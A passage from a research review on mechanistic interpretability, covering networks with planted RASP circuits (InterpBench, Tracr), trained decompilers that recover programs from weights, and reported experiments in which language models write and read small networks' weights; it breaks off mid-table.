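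Geiger and colleagues prove that if the training loss reaches zero on all pairs, the program correctly predicts the effect of every such swap. They consider a program that does this a faithful interpretation of the network. In larger networks, researchers can't test all pairs, so they rely on a sample.

The guarantee also covers only what the program describes. In one experiment, a network is given four handwritten digits in a square, and the digit at the top left determines which of the other three it should name. The program specifies how to choose the digit but treats the recognition of handwriting as a single unexplained step. This omission did no harm in the experiment, because the main aim was to build networks that generalise better. As a label for training an interpreter, though, such a program would be correct but would leave out most of what the network does.

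### Keeping the rest of the network out of it

Ordinary interchange training never swaps the parts of the network that have no assigned role. Gupta and colleagues found that these parts often affected the output, even in networks that passed every test on the assigned parts, so the program was an incomplete label for those networks.

Their strict version adds a second kind of swap, which replaces the activations of a part with no assigned role with those from the source input and requires the output to remain correct for the base input. A third term in the loss rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped. In the strictly trained networks, swapping a single part outside the planted circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues measured the John-and-Mary circuit found by hand in GPT-2 small, and some parts outside that circuit had more effect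 than some parts inside it.

*InterpBench* is a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits, made using strict training. Of these, 85 were trained to follow networks compiled from RASP programs, and the other follows a simplified version of the John-and-Mary circuit. The 85 were given more attention heads than the compiled networks so that some heads would have no role, as one would expect in an ordinary network.

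Stricter tests suggest that the labels are good but not perfect. Gupta and colleagues took 16 of the networks and replaced everything outside the planted circuit with its average activation, all at once. If the circuit alone produced the output, this should have made no difference. Accuracy stayed above 90% in seven networks, but it fell to 63% in one that only had to copy its input. In the network for the fraction program, no output stayed within 0.05 of the right value, and only 84% came within 0.25, which is a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues argue that changing so many parts together can push any network into a state it never normally enters, and that realistic networks would probably have the same problem.

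A different explanation is that strict training originally swapped only one unassigned part at a time. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, suggest that several unassigned parts could then do the same job and compensate for the one being swapped. They changed the procedure to swap, on average, a random half of these parts together. Gupta and colleagues adopted the change for the 69 networks they added later, but evaluated only the earlier ones in detail. Anders also examined the tasks in the early networks and found that some did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation. He considered five of them the most robust.

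### How closely do planted networks resemble ordinary ones?

Gupta and colleagues made two comparisons with ordinarily trained networks. For the fraction program, they drew a histogram of the weights in each kind of network and calculated how far it diverged from the ordinary network's histogram, with 0 meaning the two were identical. They also ran an automatic circuit finder on networks for five tasks, removed the parts it rejected at various thresholds, and checked whether accuracy changed in the same way as in ordinary networks.

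| Compared with an ordinarily trained network | Compiled | Interchange training | Strict interchange training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence of weight histograms (0 = identical) | 6.87 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Correlation of accuracy after removing parts (1 = perfect) | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

On both measures, the strictly trained networks come much closer than compiled ones. They score slightly worse than networks given ordinary interchange training, perhaps because strict training adds constraints. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small for firm conclusions.

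However, the histogram is weak evidence. It shows how many weights have each size but not which units they connect, so two networks could have identical histograms and different mechanisms. The second comparison is more informative about structure, but it depends on one circuit finder and only five tasks.

Planting a program may also leave traces in the network. When Gupta and colleagues compared several circuit finders on these networks, some of the ones that use gradients (how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly) did badly. The networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they passed every swap test. An interpreter could learn to use such traces, which would be missing from the networks it is eventually meant for.

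Each network in *InterpBench* also performs only one small task, whereas a language model performs many, often with the same neurons. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to reproduce this by planting several circuits in one transformer and making them share a feed-forward layer. They designed four tasks, including checking whether brackets balance and deleting repeated letters, and put a token at the start of each input to indicate the task. In swaps between tasks, a letter from one task might not exist in the other, so they replaced such letters with random ones from the right alphabet.

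They hoped that individual neurons in the shared layer would serve several tasks, but they ran out of time to check. The set-up doesn't guarantee this, because a layer can serve two tasks with separate groups of neurons. They could have forced the tasks onto the same neurons but preferred to see whether training would produce the overlap on its own. This work does not yet show whether strict training yields labelled networks with such neurons.

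### Where do the programs come from?

A compiler needs programs, and people find RASP hard to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer tried to get language models to write the programs for *TracrBench*, which consists of 121 programs and their compiled transformers. Each program had to run without errors, agree with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 test inputs, pass the compiler's own validator, and compile into a transformer that gave the right answers on the same inputs.

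In 2024, Thurnherr and Scheurer tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, a model since superseded, could write RASP programs for 101 tasks. With 20 worked examples in the prompt and five attempts at each task, it wrote correct programs for 57. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so its difficulty was with RASP rather than the algorithms. Most successes were on easy tasks, and when Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each task by the number of RASP operations in its program, the score fell to 0.29 out of 1. They wrote the missing programs by hand and expected later models to do better.

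Later models can very probably write short programs in a documented language, because that looks easier than interpreting raw weights, and Takehi and colleagues report some success at interpreting weights with GPT-6 Astra. A current score on the *TracrBench* tasks would show whether they can.

Even so, Thurnherr and Scheurer acknowledge that 121 programs are far too few to train an interpreter. Researchers who train decompilers instead generate programs at random, which gives them as many as they need. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that these programs are often hard to understand and do not correspond to realistic algorithms.

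One program can also serve as the label for many networks. Sun and Toneva made their permutation networks by using strict training to produce networks with different architectures and weights for each RASP program. This gives an interpreter practice in recognising one mechanism in several forms, but adds no new mechanisms.

Training a network takes much more computing time than compiling one. Each network in *InterpBench* usually took between one and eight hours to train on one graphics processor. At that rate, training 550,000 networks, one for each example in the decompiler training set mentioned earlier, would take a thousand processors between three weeks and six months. That would be expensive, but a large laboratory could do it, whereas it could not analyse that many networks by hand.

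### What RASP can and cannot express

Because these labels are RASP programs, the language also limits which mechanisms an interpreter can learn about, though it covers a fair amount. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for reversing, counting and sorting, and one that checks whether brackets balance. The bracket checker uses the fraction program twice, once for opening brackets and once for closing ones. Brackets balance if the opening fraction is never below the closing fraction and the two are equal at the end. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) gives a RASP program for a sentence-parsing task.

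RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers to run in each pass. A language model can still continue a computation over many passes, because it produces one token at a time and reads each new token back in. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) treats RASP programs the same way, taking the output at the last position as the next token.

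A select operation must also evaluate each pair of positions independently. A real attention head compares the scores of all positions and can concentrate on the highest. *PENCIL* (2025) defines an extended language that allows such comparisons. In RASP itself, finding the largest number takes more steps, because the program has to count how many numbers exceed each one and then select those with a count of 0.

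Boolean RASP is a simplified version of the language in which every value is true or false and programs have no numerical positions. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) shows that these programs can be converted into transformers whose heads each attend to a single position, and vice versa. Both recognise exactly the star-free languages. This class includes the rule "every a comes before every b" but not "the run of a's has even length", so Boolean RASP could not describe the networks that Atkinson trained to accept only even runs. Full RASP can, by checking whether the length is divisible by 2.

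That one-line solution works because RASP allows almost any elementwise operation. A program can test in a single step whether each number in a list is prime, and *InterpBench* contains a network for this task. For inputs from a fixed list, the compiler implements such a step as a lookup table. The label "tests whether each number is prime" is then little more than a behaviour label, because the network stores the answers and does no division. Many other tasks in the collection, such as cubing each number or taking its sine, are of the same kind.

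Other computations in language models have no natural counterpart in RASP. A real attention head can give one word 70% of its attention and another 30%, but a RASP aggregate gives every selected position equal weight. RASP programs also output definite answers, as Lindner and colleagues note, whereas parts of a language model often just make some next words a little more likely and others less. RASP could be extended to cover both, but someone would still have to know the algorithm to write it down. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language.

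## Can interpreters trained on planted programs recover them?

Compiled networks come with exact programs and are very easy to make, so researchers have used them to train decompilers. Thurnherr and Riesen had the most success: their decompiler produced a program with the right outputs for 73% of the compiled networks in their test. Interpreters trained on networks with learned weights have done far worse, and nobody in these projects tried a decompiler on an ordinarily trained transformer.

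### Generating half a million programs

Thurnherr and Riesen generated their programs at random. The generator starts with a pool that holds only the input tokens and their positions. It repeatedly picks an operation, fills the operation's inputs with suitable values from the pool, and adds the result to the pool. The five operations are select, aggregate, map (elementwise on one sequence), sequence map (elementwise on two) and selector width, which counts how many positions each position selects. The generator picks each operation about as often as it occurs in handwritten RASP programs. In a second phase, it removes values from the pool once it has used them. Most operations turn several inputs into one output, so the pool shrinks until one value is left, and that value becomes the program's output.

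They had to discard most of these programs. Some caused errors in the compiler, *Tracr*, and others compiled into networks that did not implement them correctly. They also excluded programs with more than two sequence maps, which could take minutes to compile instead of less than a second, and dropped the largest tenth of the networks to keep the decompiler small. About 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines remained (Thurnherr has also given the number as 550,000). Thurnherr worried that these might cover too little of what RASP can express, but saw no way around this because nobody can train on networks that the compiler cannot produce.

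### From weight matrices to code

Transformers read and write sequences of tokens, but a network's weights have no natural order. Thurnherr and Riesen turned each weight matrix into one token. They wrote its entries as a list, attached a short code for the matrix's shape, position and role in the network, and padded the lists with zeros to equal length. Each compiled network became 8 to 42 tokens. Making one token per layer, or cutting all the weights into pieces without regard to matrix boundaries, worked slightly worse.

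Each line of code became four tokens, one for the operation and three for its inputs, with a filler token in unused places. The program below counts how often each letter occurs, then takes the absolute value of each count. The second step is pointless, but random programs can contain such steps. For "hello", the program outputs 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

| Line of code | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
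|---|---|---|---|---|
| same = select(tokens, tokens, ==) | select | tokens | tokens | == |
| count = selector_width(same) | selector width | same | filler | filler |
| out = map(abs, count) | map | abs | count | filler |

The decompiler uses a design adapted from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. An encoder processes all the matrix tokens together. A decoder then writes the program one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the program tokens it has already written.

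### Exact matches and equivalent programs

Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 newly generated programs in two ways. In one test, the decoder predicted each token given the correct earlier tokens. In the other, it was given its own earlier predictions instead, as it would be in real use, where the program is unknown.

| Decompiled program | Correct earlier tokens supplied | Decompiler writes everything |
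|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Runs without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract reports more than 30% exact matches and more than 70% equivalent programs, but these figures come from different tests. In the second test, which matters in practice, the decompiler works from its own earlier lines, and 26% of programs matched exactly while 73% were equivalent. More programs were equivalent in this test probably because the decompiler could stay consistent with what it had already written. For example, two lines that don't depend on each other can go in either order, and a decompiler that would have started with one tends to make mistakes when it is given the other first.

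Exact matches are so rare partly because a single wrong token spoils the match. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then a program of n tokens is entirely right with probability pⁿ. A seven-line program has 28 tokens. Since 0.958²⁸ ≈ 0.30, a decompiler that gets 95.8% of tokens right would reproduce only 30% of such programs. To reproduce 73% of them, it would need to get 98.9% of tokens right, because 0.989²⁸ ≈ 0.73. Real errors are not fully independent, but the formula fits fairly well. With p = 0.958, it predicts that 89% of seven-line programs would have at least 90% of their tokens right, which means at most two wrong. In the test where the decompiler was given the correct earlier tokens, about 85% of programs met that 90% threshold.

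The other reason is that different programs can do the same thing. Suppose the decompiler recovers the letter-counting program but replaces abs with a step that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. One token in twelve is wrong, but the outputs are the same because a count is never negative. Thurnherr and Riesen show a test program in which this happened. Because the compiler turns such steps into lookup tables, both versions probably give identical weights. In that case, no decompiler could tell which version the label contains, so it is unfair to mark one of them wrong.

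But 73% is too high a figure for faithful explanations, since it includes any program with the right outputs, whatever its steps. The proportion of faithful programs must lie between 26% and 73%. Thurnherr and Riesen could have narrowed this range with little extra work by compiling the decompiler's programs and comparing the resulting weights with those of the subject models.

### What more and cleaner data added

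Thurnherr spent more than a month on other architectures and ways of making tokens, without any reliable gain. Better data helped much more. He started with a simplified task that left out the elementwise operations and allowed only equality as a condition for selecting. These are the exact matches he got with the correct earlier tokens supplied:

| Task | Training programs | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
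| Simplified | 30,000 | 25% |
| Simplified | 120,000 | 34% |
| Simplified, wrongly compiled networks removed | at most 120,000 | 40% |
| Full | 50,000 | about 15% |
| Full | about 550,000 | 30.6% |

Quadrupling the data added 9 percentage points, and removing networks with wrong labels added another 6. Wrong labels are therefore a concern for the other sources too, since most contain errors that are harder to filter out. Eleven times as much data doubled the number of exact matches on the full task. Compiled networks are easy to produce, so training on more of them could probably still improve a decompiler a good deal.

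### Longer programs, written in one go

Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis at Cambridge, tackled the same problem with much larger interpreters and recovered far fewer programs. He used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it from scratch. With 300,000 compiled networks, interpreters of 125 million and 377 million weights both overfitted, which means that they kept improving on the training networks while getting worse on new ones. Baker then moved to about 900,000 networks, with programs of up to 15 lines, and an interpreter of 774 million weights. It got 73% of tokens right but only 0.4% of whole programs. (Thurnherr and Riesen's 73% counts whole programs, so the two figures match only by coincidence.)

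The programs were longer, which lowers the chance of getting every token right. Baker's interpreter also predicted all the tokens at once, so it could not adjust later lines to earlier ones. He thought that writing one token at a time would help, but didn't have time to try it. He didn't count equivalent programs as correct either, and his scoring compared programs line by line. If the interpreter left out a line, all later lines moved up and usually counted as wrong.

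Most of the examined mistakes involved elementwise steps. An aggregate needs a feed-forward layer after its attention head, and the compiler may merge an unrelated map into the same layer. In one typical case, the interpreter found the aggregates but missed three maps, two of which had been merged into the same layers as aggregates. It also confused similar elementwise functions, such as "less than" and "less than or equal to".

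Atkinson mentions a related project by Langosco, Baker and colleagues, *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* (2024), which also generated RASP code from compiled networks.

### Were the tests too easy?

Thurnherr and Riesen tested on programs from the same generator that had produced their training programs, and so did Baker. Thurnherr and Riesen generated a fresh test set, but Baker's scores come from a tenth of his data that he had also used to choose the size of the interpreter. Neither test shows how well a decompiler would handle programs that someone wrote for a purpose.

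Some test programs may even have been in the training data. About 5% of the 10,000 programs Thurnherr and Riesen examined had an exact duplicate among them. Their training set is more than 50 times as large, so a test program is more likely to have a duplicate there. They do not mention removing test programs that also appear in the training set. Memorisation could therefore account for a noticeable part of the 26%.

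Random programs can also do very little. If a variable only takes values from 1 to 5 and the next line checks whether it is less than 6, the result is always true, and anything computed from that result alone is constant too. Baker found that the programs his generator produced often gave the same output for every input, especially when they were long. For a network that implements such a program, any program with the same constant output counts as equivalent, even if it has nothing else in common with the original.

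Thurnherr and Riesen's programs probably had the same problem, since so many of them shared their outputs with others. Thurnherr at first suspected that many of the equivalent answers were programs that output nothing, but when he checked, the decompiler seemed to recover more complicated functions as well. Neither project reports how many test programs were constant, or how often a decompiler would succeed by writing the most common function without using the weights, so it is hard to say how impressive 73% is. The exact matches are better evidence that the decompiler uses the weights, because a lucky guess would have to get at least 20 tokens right.

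Neither project tried programs longer than 15 lines. Longer programs are harder both to compile and to recover. Baker found that compiling 30 operations took 0.2 seconds on average, but sometimes took 15 seconds or never finished. He set a time limit that cut off about 40% of programs, which must have removed many of the more complicated ones.

The 121 compiled programs in *TracrBench* would be a useful test of whether decompilers trained on random programs can also recover programs written for a specific purpose. The weights would be of a familiar kind, so they could not explain a poor score. Some of the programs may be too long for the existing decompilers or use steps outside their vocabulary, but the rest would still be usable.

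### From compiled to trained networks

A programmer could decompile compiled networks without training an interpreter, by writing software that reverses the compiler's fixed rules. Baker considered this but decided against it, because such software would work only on the compiler's own output. He hoped that a trained interpreter could eventually work on other networks too, and he took two steps toward that goal.

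He first compressed the compiled networks with a method based on the one in *Tracr*. He then took networks of the same shape with random weights and trained all their weights, not just the compression matrix, to match the compiled network's final output and the output of each layer. He calls these models "natural", but ordinary training does not specify what each layer should compute.

| Subject models | Number | Interpreter's weights | Tokens right | Programs at least 90% right | Programs entirely right |
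|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 774 million | 73% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 377 million | 66% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| All weights learned | 71,000 | 377 million | 60% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Baker trained a separate interpreter for each row, so no interpreter was trained on compiled weights and then tested on learned ones. The last interpreter was trained on the same kind of network it was tested on, and it still recovered no programs.

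Baker found getting 60% of tokens right impressive for networks with so few constraints. The score may be less impressive than it looks, because many tokens are easy to guess. Each line in his format has five tokens, including fillers for unused inputs and a name for the line's result. He gives no score for an interpreter that knows what typical programs look like but never sees the weights. For the networks with learned weights, 89% of the answers were more than half right, but only 1% were more than 80% right. An interpreter that had mostly learned the usual form of a program might produce similar results.

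However, the table does not prove that learned weights are unreadable, because the number of networks falls along with the accuracy. Compression gave each network slightly different noise, and Baker thinks the interpreter used this noise to memorise individual networks, which would be harder with more of them. He stopped at 150,000 because each took about 8 minutes of processor time, compared with 0.2 seconds for compiling one. At 8 to 10 minutes each, a thousand processor cores could make 900,000 networks of either kind in less than a week. That was too expensive for a master's thesis, but it would be a small experiment for a large laboratory, and it would show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the lack of data.

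Baker also had two ideas that would need fewer resources. One was to start from the interpreter that had already learned to read compiled networks. The other was to add copies of each network with its units reordered, which Atkinson later found very helpful with image classifiers. Thurnherr and Riesen, who published a year after Baker, likewise proposed continuing their decompiler's training on compressed networks. This is reasonable because their decompiler was much better than Baker's to begin with, but Baker's results suggest that it won't be easy.

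Ordinarily trained transformers would be harder still. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* describes the three projects as attempts to recover programs from compiled networks, unlike its own procedure, which starts from ordinarily trained ones. The programs it extracted show that better accuracy alone would not be enough:

- **Unequal attention.** In two transformers for nested brackets, attention weighted opening and closing brackets differently. The procedure could describe this only because it used an extended version of RASP, which the existing decompilers cannot write.
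- **Unfamiliar steps.** Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler must choose every token from 32 options. For a step like the one in the sorting program that matched nothing in the library, it would have to name some other step.
- **Larger matrices.** Their decompiler accepts at most 2,000 numbers per matrix. In a transformer with only 64 activations per position, a feed-forward matrix typically has 64 × 256 = 16,384.

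All three obstacles come from design choices that researchers could change, but they would then need labelled networks that use the extended language. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) offer one possible source in *Learning Transformer Programs*. They train a modified transformer on data, under restrictions that let them convert the result into a program. Labels from such networks would describe algorithms learned in training, which would be more realistic than random programs. The restrictions would still make the weights differ from those of ordinary transformers.

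### An interpreter a thousand times the size of its subject

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler is about a thousand times as large as the networks it can decompile. The dimensions they list for it imply roughly 30 million weights, so those networks would have a few tens of thousands. At the same ratio, a network with a billion weights would need a decompiler with a trillion, and a laboratory would have to spend far more on interpreting its largest model than on building it. Thurnherr thinks this rules out using the method on frontier models unless the ratio falls sharply.

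Interpreters have also been much larger than their subjects in work outside RASP. Atkinson used an interpreter with 400 million weights for image classifiers with 1.2 million, only 400,000 of which he had retrained. He observes that every paper so far has used a medium-sized model to interpret a small or tiny one, and that nobody knows whether a smaller model can interpret a larger one.

However, these projects do not show that the ratio has to be so high. Of the decompilers Thurnherr and Riesen tried, the one with the fewest layers and the narrowest activations did best, so an even smaller one might have done as well. Baker shrank his interpreter for compressed networks from 377 million weights to 10 million and got similar accuracy on new networks. Part of a decompiler's capacity presumably goes into learning RASP itself, and that part would not have to grow with the subject model.

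Thurnherr and Riesen suggest making the task smaller. An interpreter could look for one feature, such as a backdoor, as Langosco et al. trained theirs to do in *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*. It could also analyse a large network one component at a time, which would keep the interpreter small, but Atkinson points out that cutting a model into parts may lose something important about how it works. Using a general language model would avoid the need to build a special interpreter, and *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that such models can already turn game-playing strategies into the weights of small networks.

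### Is RASP code an explanation?

Even a perfect decompiler might produce programs that people can't understand. Thurnherr and Riesen concede that their output is not really human-readable, since working out what 5 to 12 lines do can take a person several minutes. Thurnherr compares going from weights to RASP with going from binary to assembly code, the low-level instructions of a processor. The algorithm becomes easier to follow, but people would learn little about a model's goals or plans from a billion lines of such code.

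Some of this difficulty comes from using random programs. The three-line program that *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms* extracted for finding the most frequent character is much easier to follow. Code is also easier to check than a description in English, because anyone can run it on new inputs and compare the results with the network's. Thurnherr and Riesen could measure equivalence on 1,000 programs without reading them.

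Thurnherr considers readability a smaller problem than the unrealistic weights or the size ratio. He expects researchers could build further layers of explanation on top of the code, as programmers build on assembly. He also suggests skipping the code and training an interpreter to report a model's interesting characteristics directly. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* similarly argues that researchers have neglected interpreters that answer questions about a model without reconstructing its mechanism. Such an interpreter might be smaller, and its answers would be easier to read. But it would need labels for those characteristics, and a random RASP program has no goals or plans to label.

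## Can general language models write and read weights without such training?

A decompiler needs to train on hundreds of thousands of labelled networks before it can read any. A general language model might get around the shortage in two ways. It could write a network's weights to a design that it also states, which would give the network a mechanism label. Or it could already be able to read the weights of trained networks, so nobody would have to collect labels. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can both write and read weights. But so far the networks it writes look very unlike trained ones, and it reads much less from trained networks than an interpreter would need to.

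### What the MIT group reported

Takehi and colleagues, who work at MIT, describe Astra's abilities as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that their experiments mix very different techniques. In some, Astra saw only the raw numbers. In others, it could write Python programs to analyse the network, and sometimes it could run the network too. These are the main experiments:

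| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | raw weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | raw weights | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | raw weights and a recording of one failure | success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks for three small video games | 20,000 | no tools | outscored a trained network in 1 of 3 |
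| Find the attention heads that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | Python | correct in 3 of 3 networks |
| Pick the more sycophantic of two language models | 270 million | Python | failed |
| The same, with attention patterns visible | 270 million | Python and limited runs | 3 of 3 |
| Improve a language model's maths | 800 million | Python and 50 runs | score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The last result attracted the most attention. According to Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the language model often got stuck repeating itself. Astra traced this to one direction in the activations that two layers produce, and removed it by editing 0.016% of the weights. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. As Takehi and colleagues say, the edit added no mathematical ability, but Astra had correctly located the cause of a fault in an ordinarily trained model. The researchers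 ran this experiment only once for each number of permitted runs, so nobody knows how often it would work. They published complete logs of the experiments, and an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from them.

The copying heads are more relevant to mechanism labels, because Takehi and colleagues could compare Astra's answers with measurements. Astra found exactly the right heads in all three networks by multiplying weight matrices, a method that human researchers had already published. Nanda, in a post cited in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, calls Astra "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research" and does not find this spooky. If he is right, this ability would still help with the supply of labels, because such analysis takes people weeks per network.

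### Writing a network to a design

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* is by a small team at the Alan Turing Institute, who repeated some of the experiments in three days, starting the day after the MIT report appeared. Most of its results rest on one to five runs. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote most of the code, and nobody independent has reviewed it. Only large differences in the results are therefore worth taking seriously.

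The main writing test used Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks. Astra received the game's source code and the shape of a network with 20,486 weights, and had to write out every weight in a single reply. In the MIT experiment, its network scored 517, against 25 for a network trained by trial and error for 500 million steps. In the replication, its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The score of 25 is a somewhat weak baseline, because other researchers have reported about 679 for a well-tuned version of the same training method, although their set-up may differ.

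To check whether Astra had memorised a Breakout network, the Turing researchers also asked it for networks to play their own mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. The network for normal Breakout scored almost nothing on these versions, but the new networks averaged 515 on both, which shows that Astra works from the rules it is given.

Its method is to invent a strategy and then translate it into weights, much as *Tracr* translates RASP, but without a fixed set of translation rules. In the Breakout network, two units in the first layer register the ball's direction. Another four work out in which column the ball will come down, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and the second layer then steers the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks entirely. It uses only 6 of its 32 first-layer units, and its weights look nothing like those of a trained network:

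| Breakout network | Share of weights in use | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

With weights in the hundreds, a unit's total is nearly always far from the point where its output changes, so the unit behaves like an on/off switch, which makes the network easy to read. The Turing researchers gave the network's weights and the rules of the game to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions and asked each for an equivalent Python program. They let the models analyse the weights with Python but told them not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both models' descriptions of the units matched the design Astra had stated when it wrote the network.

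This is a better result than any trained decompiler has achieved, and it took Astra about four minutes. At that speed, a thousand copies could decompile 550,000 such networks in a day and a half. But those networks would already have labels, because their designer had stated the design, so the result is useful mainly for checking that a network matches its stated design. It does not show that Astra could decompile a trained network, where the computation is usually spread across many units.

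### Tasks without a known program

Breakout suits this method because a few simple rules are enough to play it well, but recognising handwritten digits does not, since nobody can write down precise rules for identifying a 9. The Turing researchers asked Astra for a digit classifier of similar size without showing it any images.

| Digit classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by Astra (average of three) | 49.6% |
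| Compares each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Trained network of the same shape | 96.7% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy, so Astra did turn some general knowledge of digits into weights. All three of its networks detect strokes, loops and patches of ink, then match these against several hand-drawn versions of each digit. They classified most 0s and 1s correctly, but only about a fifth of the 9s.

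Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, gave a Claude model an easier version of this task, letting it revise its weights after seeing which digits it had confused. He found that it relied on hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning, and he saw something very similar in the network Astra had written for the board game Go. An interpreter trained on such networks would mostly learn to recognise methods that people already know. Mechanisms that emerge from training, such as the rotations in the modular addition network, would be missing from its training data unless someone had already described them.

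### Could written networks serve as training data?

None of these studies trained an interpreter on networks written by language models. The Turing researchers suggest using such networks to test interpretability methods if language models learn to write weights that look more like trained ones. To train an interpreter, researchers would also need many networks, reliable descriptions and a wide range of mechanisms.

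*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has the most evidence on the first two. The researchers let a language model write Python code that directly sets every weight in small transformers. The language model could not train anything, but after each attempt it saw the transformer's accuracy and could revise the code, typically 30 to 50 times. A second language model checked the attempts for rule-breaking and for changes a person could not understand.

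Claude Opus 5.5 did this twice for each of 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, multiplication and date conversion. All 26 final transformers were right on all 2,000 new test examples. Most implement textbook algorithms. The one for the greatest common divisor uses a version of Euclid's method, which repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). Starting from 12 and 8, this gives

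(12, 8) → (4, 8) → (4, 4) → (0, 4) → (4, 0),

so the answer is 4. Three hidden units are enough for one step, because for non-negative numbers

|A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)  
min(A, B) = ReLU(A) − ReLU(A − B).

Anyone who knows that the network repeats this block 1,000 times can predict where it will fail. For 999 and 1, it needs exactly 1,000 steps to reach (1, 0), but for 2,000 and 1 it would only get as far as (1,000, 1). The test examples used three-digit numbers, so they could not have revealed this failure.

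Mehta and colleagues then tested whether short descriptions capture the networks. Claude described each finished network in at most 200 words, then rebuilt it in a fresh session from the description and the task. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were again 100% accurate, but this is weak evidence because Claude can solve these tasks without a description. Rebuilt networks had 1.74 times as many weights as the originals on average, while networks built without the description had 2,043 times as many, so the descriptions conveyed a good deal about the design. But two networks of similar size can compute their answers differently, and Mehta and colleagues did not compare the original and rebuilt networks step by step. They acknowledge that their method depends on the model's written explanations remaining faithful to its edits.

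The written transformers did worse on language tasks. They clearly beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer on three of four tasks, but failed at recognising paraphrases. The transformer that judges whether a film review is positive detects 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses positive ones that follow a word like "not". Mehta and colleagues say that current models combine known ideas rather than invent new ones, and that nobody yet knows how to write networks with deep hierarchies of features by hand.

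Cost would probably not be the main obstacle. All the experiments in the paper, including several on predicting brain activity, cost about $17,500. The algorithmic and language tasks alone produced about 4,000 network versions, so each version cost at most about $4. At that price, 550,000 versions would cost less than $2.5 million, but most would be revisions of one another and would add few new mechanisms.

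Unrealistic weights are harder to avoid. iter.ca's *weight oracles notes* proposes training networks to answer according to a generated flowchart, then training an interpreter to recover the flowchart from their weights. A language model could supply varied flowcharts, and training would give the networks more realistic weights. But a network trained on a flowchart's answers may not follow the flowchart's steps, so the labels would need to be checked with swap tests like those in *InterpBench*.

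### Reading trained networks

A model that reads trained networks directly would avoid these problems. In the replication, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each examined four trained game-playing networks three times and named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the Turing researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, which rules out simple guessing of popular games.

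The shuffled control doesn't show how much of the network they read, however. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that the first layer gives the game away. Each network sees a 10 × 10 grid through five channels with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and passes this to 32 units. The first layer therefore has 10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000 connections, out of 17,253 weights in the whole network. For each cell and channel, Goedecke measured the combined size of the 32 weights,

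√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²),

and plotted the results as a heatmap. In the "agent" channel of the Breakout network, the bottom row stands out, because that is where the paddle moves. Cells that an object never visits supply only zeros during training, so their weights keep their small starting values. The heatmap is close to a map of where things appear in the game, and a person can often recognise the game from it.

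Astra may make something like this map without any tools. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it the colour values of a playing card as a long list of numbers, without the picture's width or height, and it correctly guessed the jack of spades. Shuffling a weight matrix would destroy such a map, so the control can't separate map reading from a deeper understanding of the network. Shuffling only the 1,253 weights outside the first layer's connections would be a better test, because if Astra still named every game, it would not have needed the rest of the network.

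In a different test, the Turing researchers trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment, including two they had invented, and asked Astra about each one three times.

| New game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the "do nothing" action hits a mole | nine holes in a 3 × 3 grid, some of them dangerous; the game's name in all three runs | which action hits the moles |
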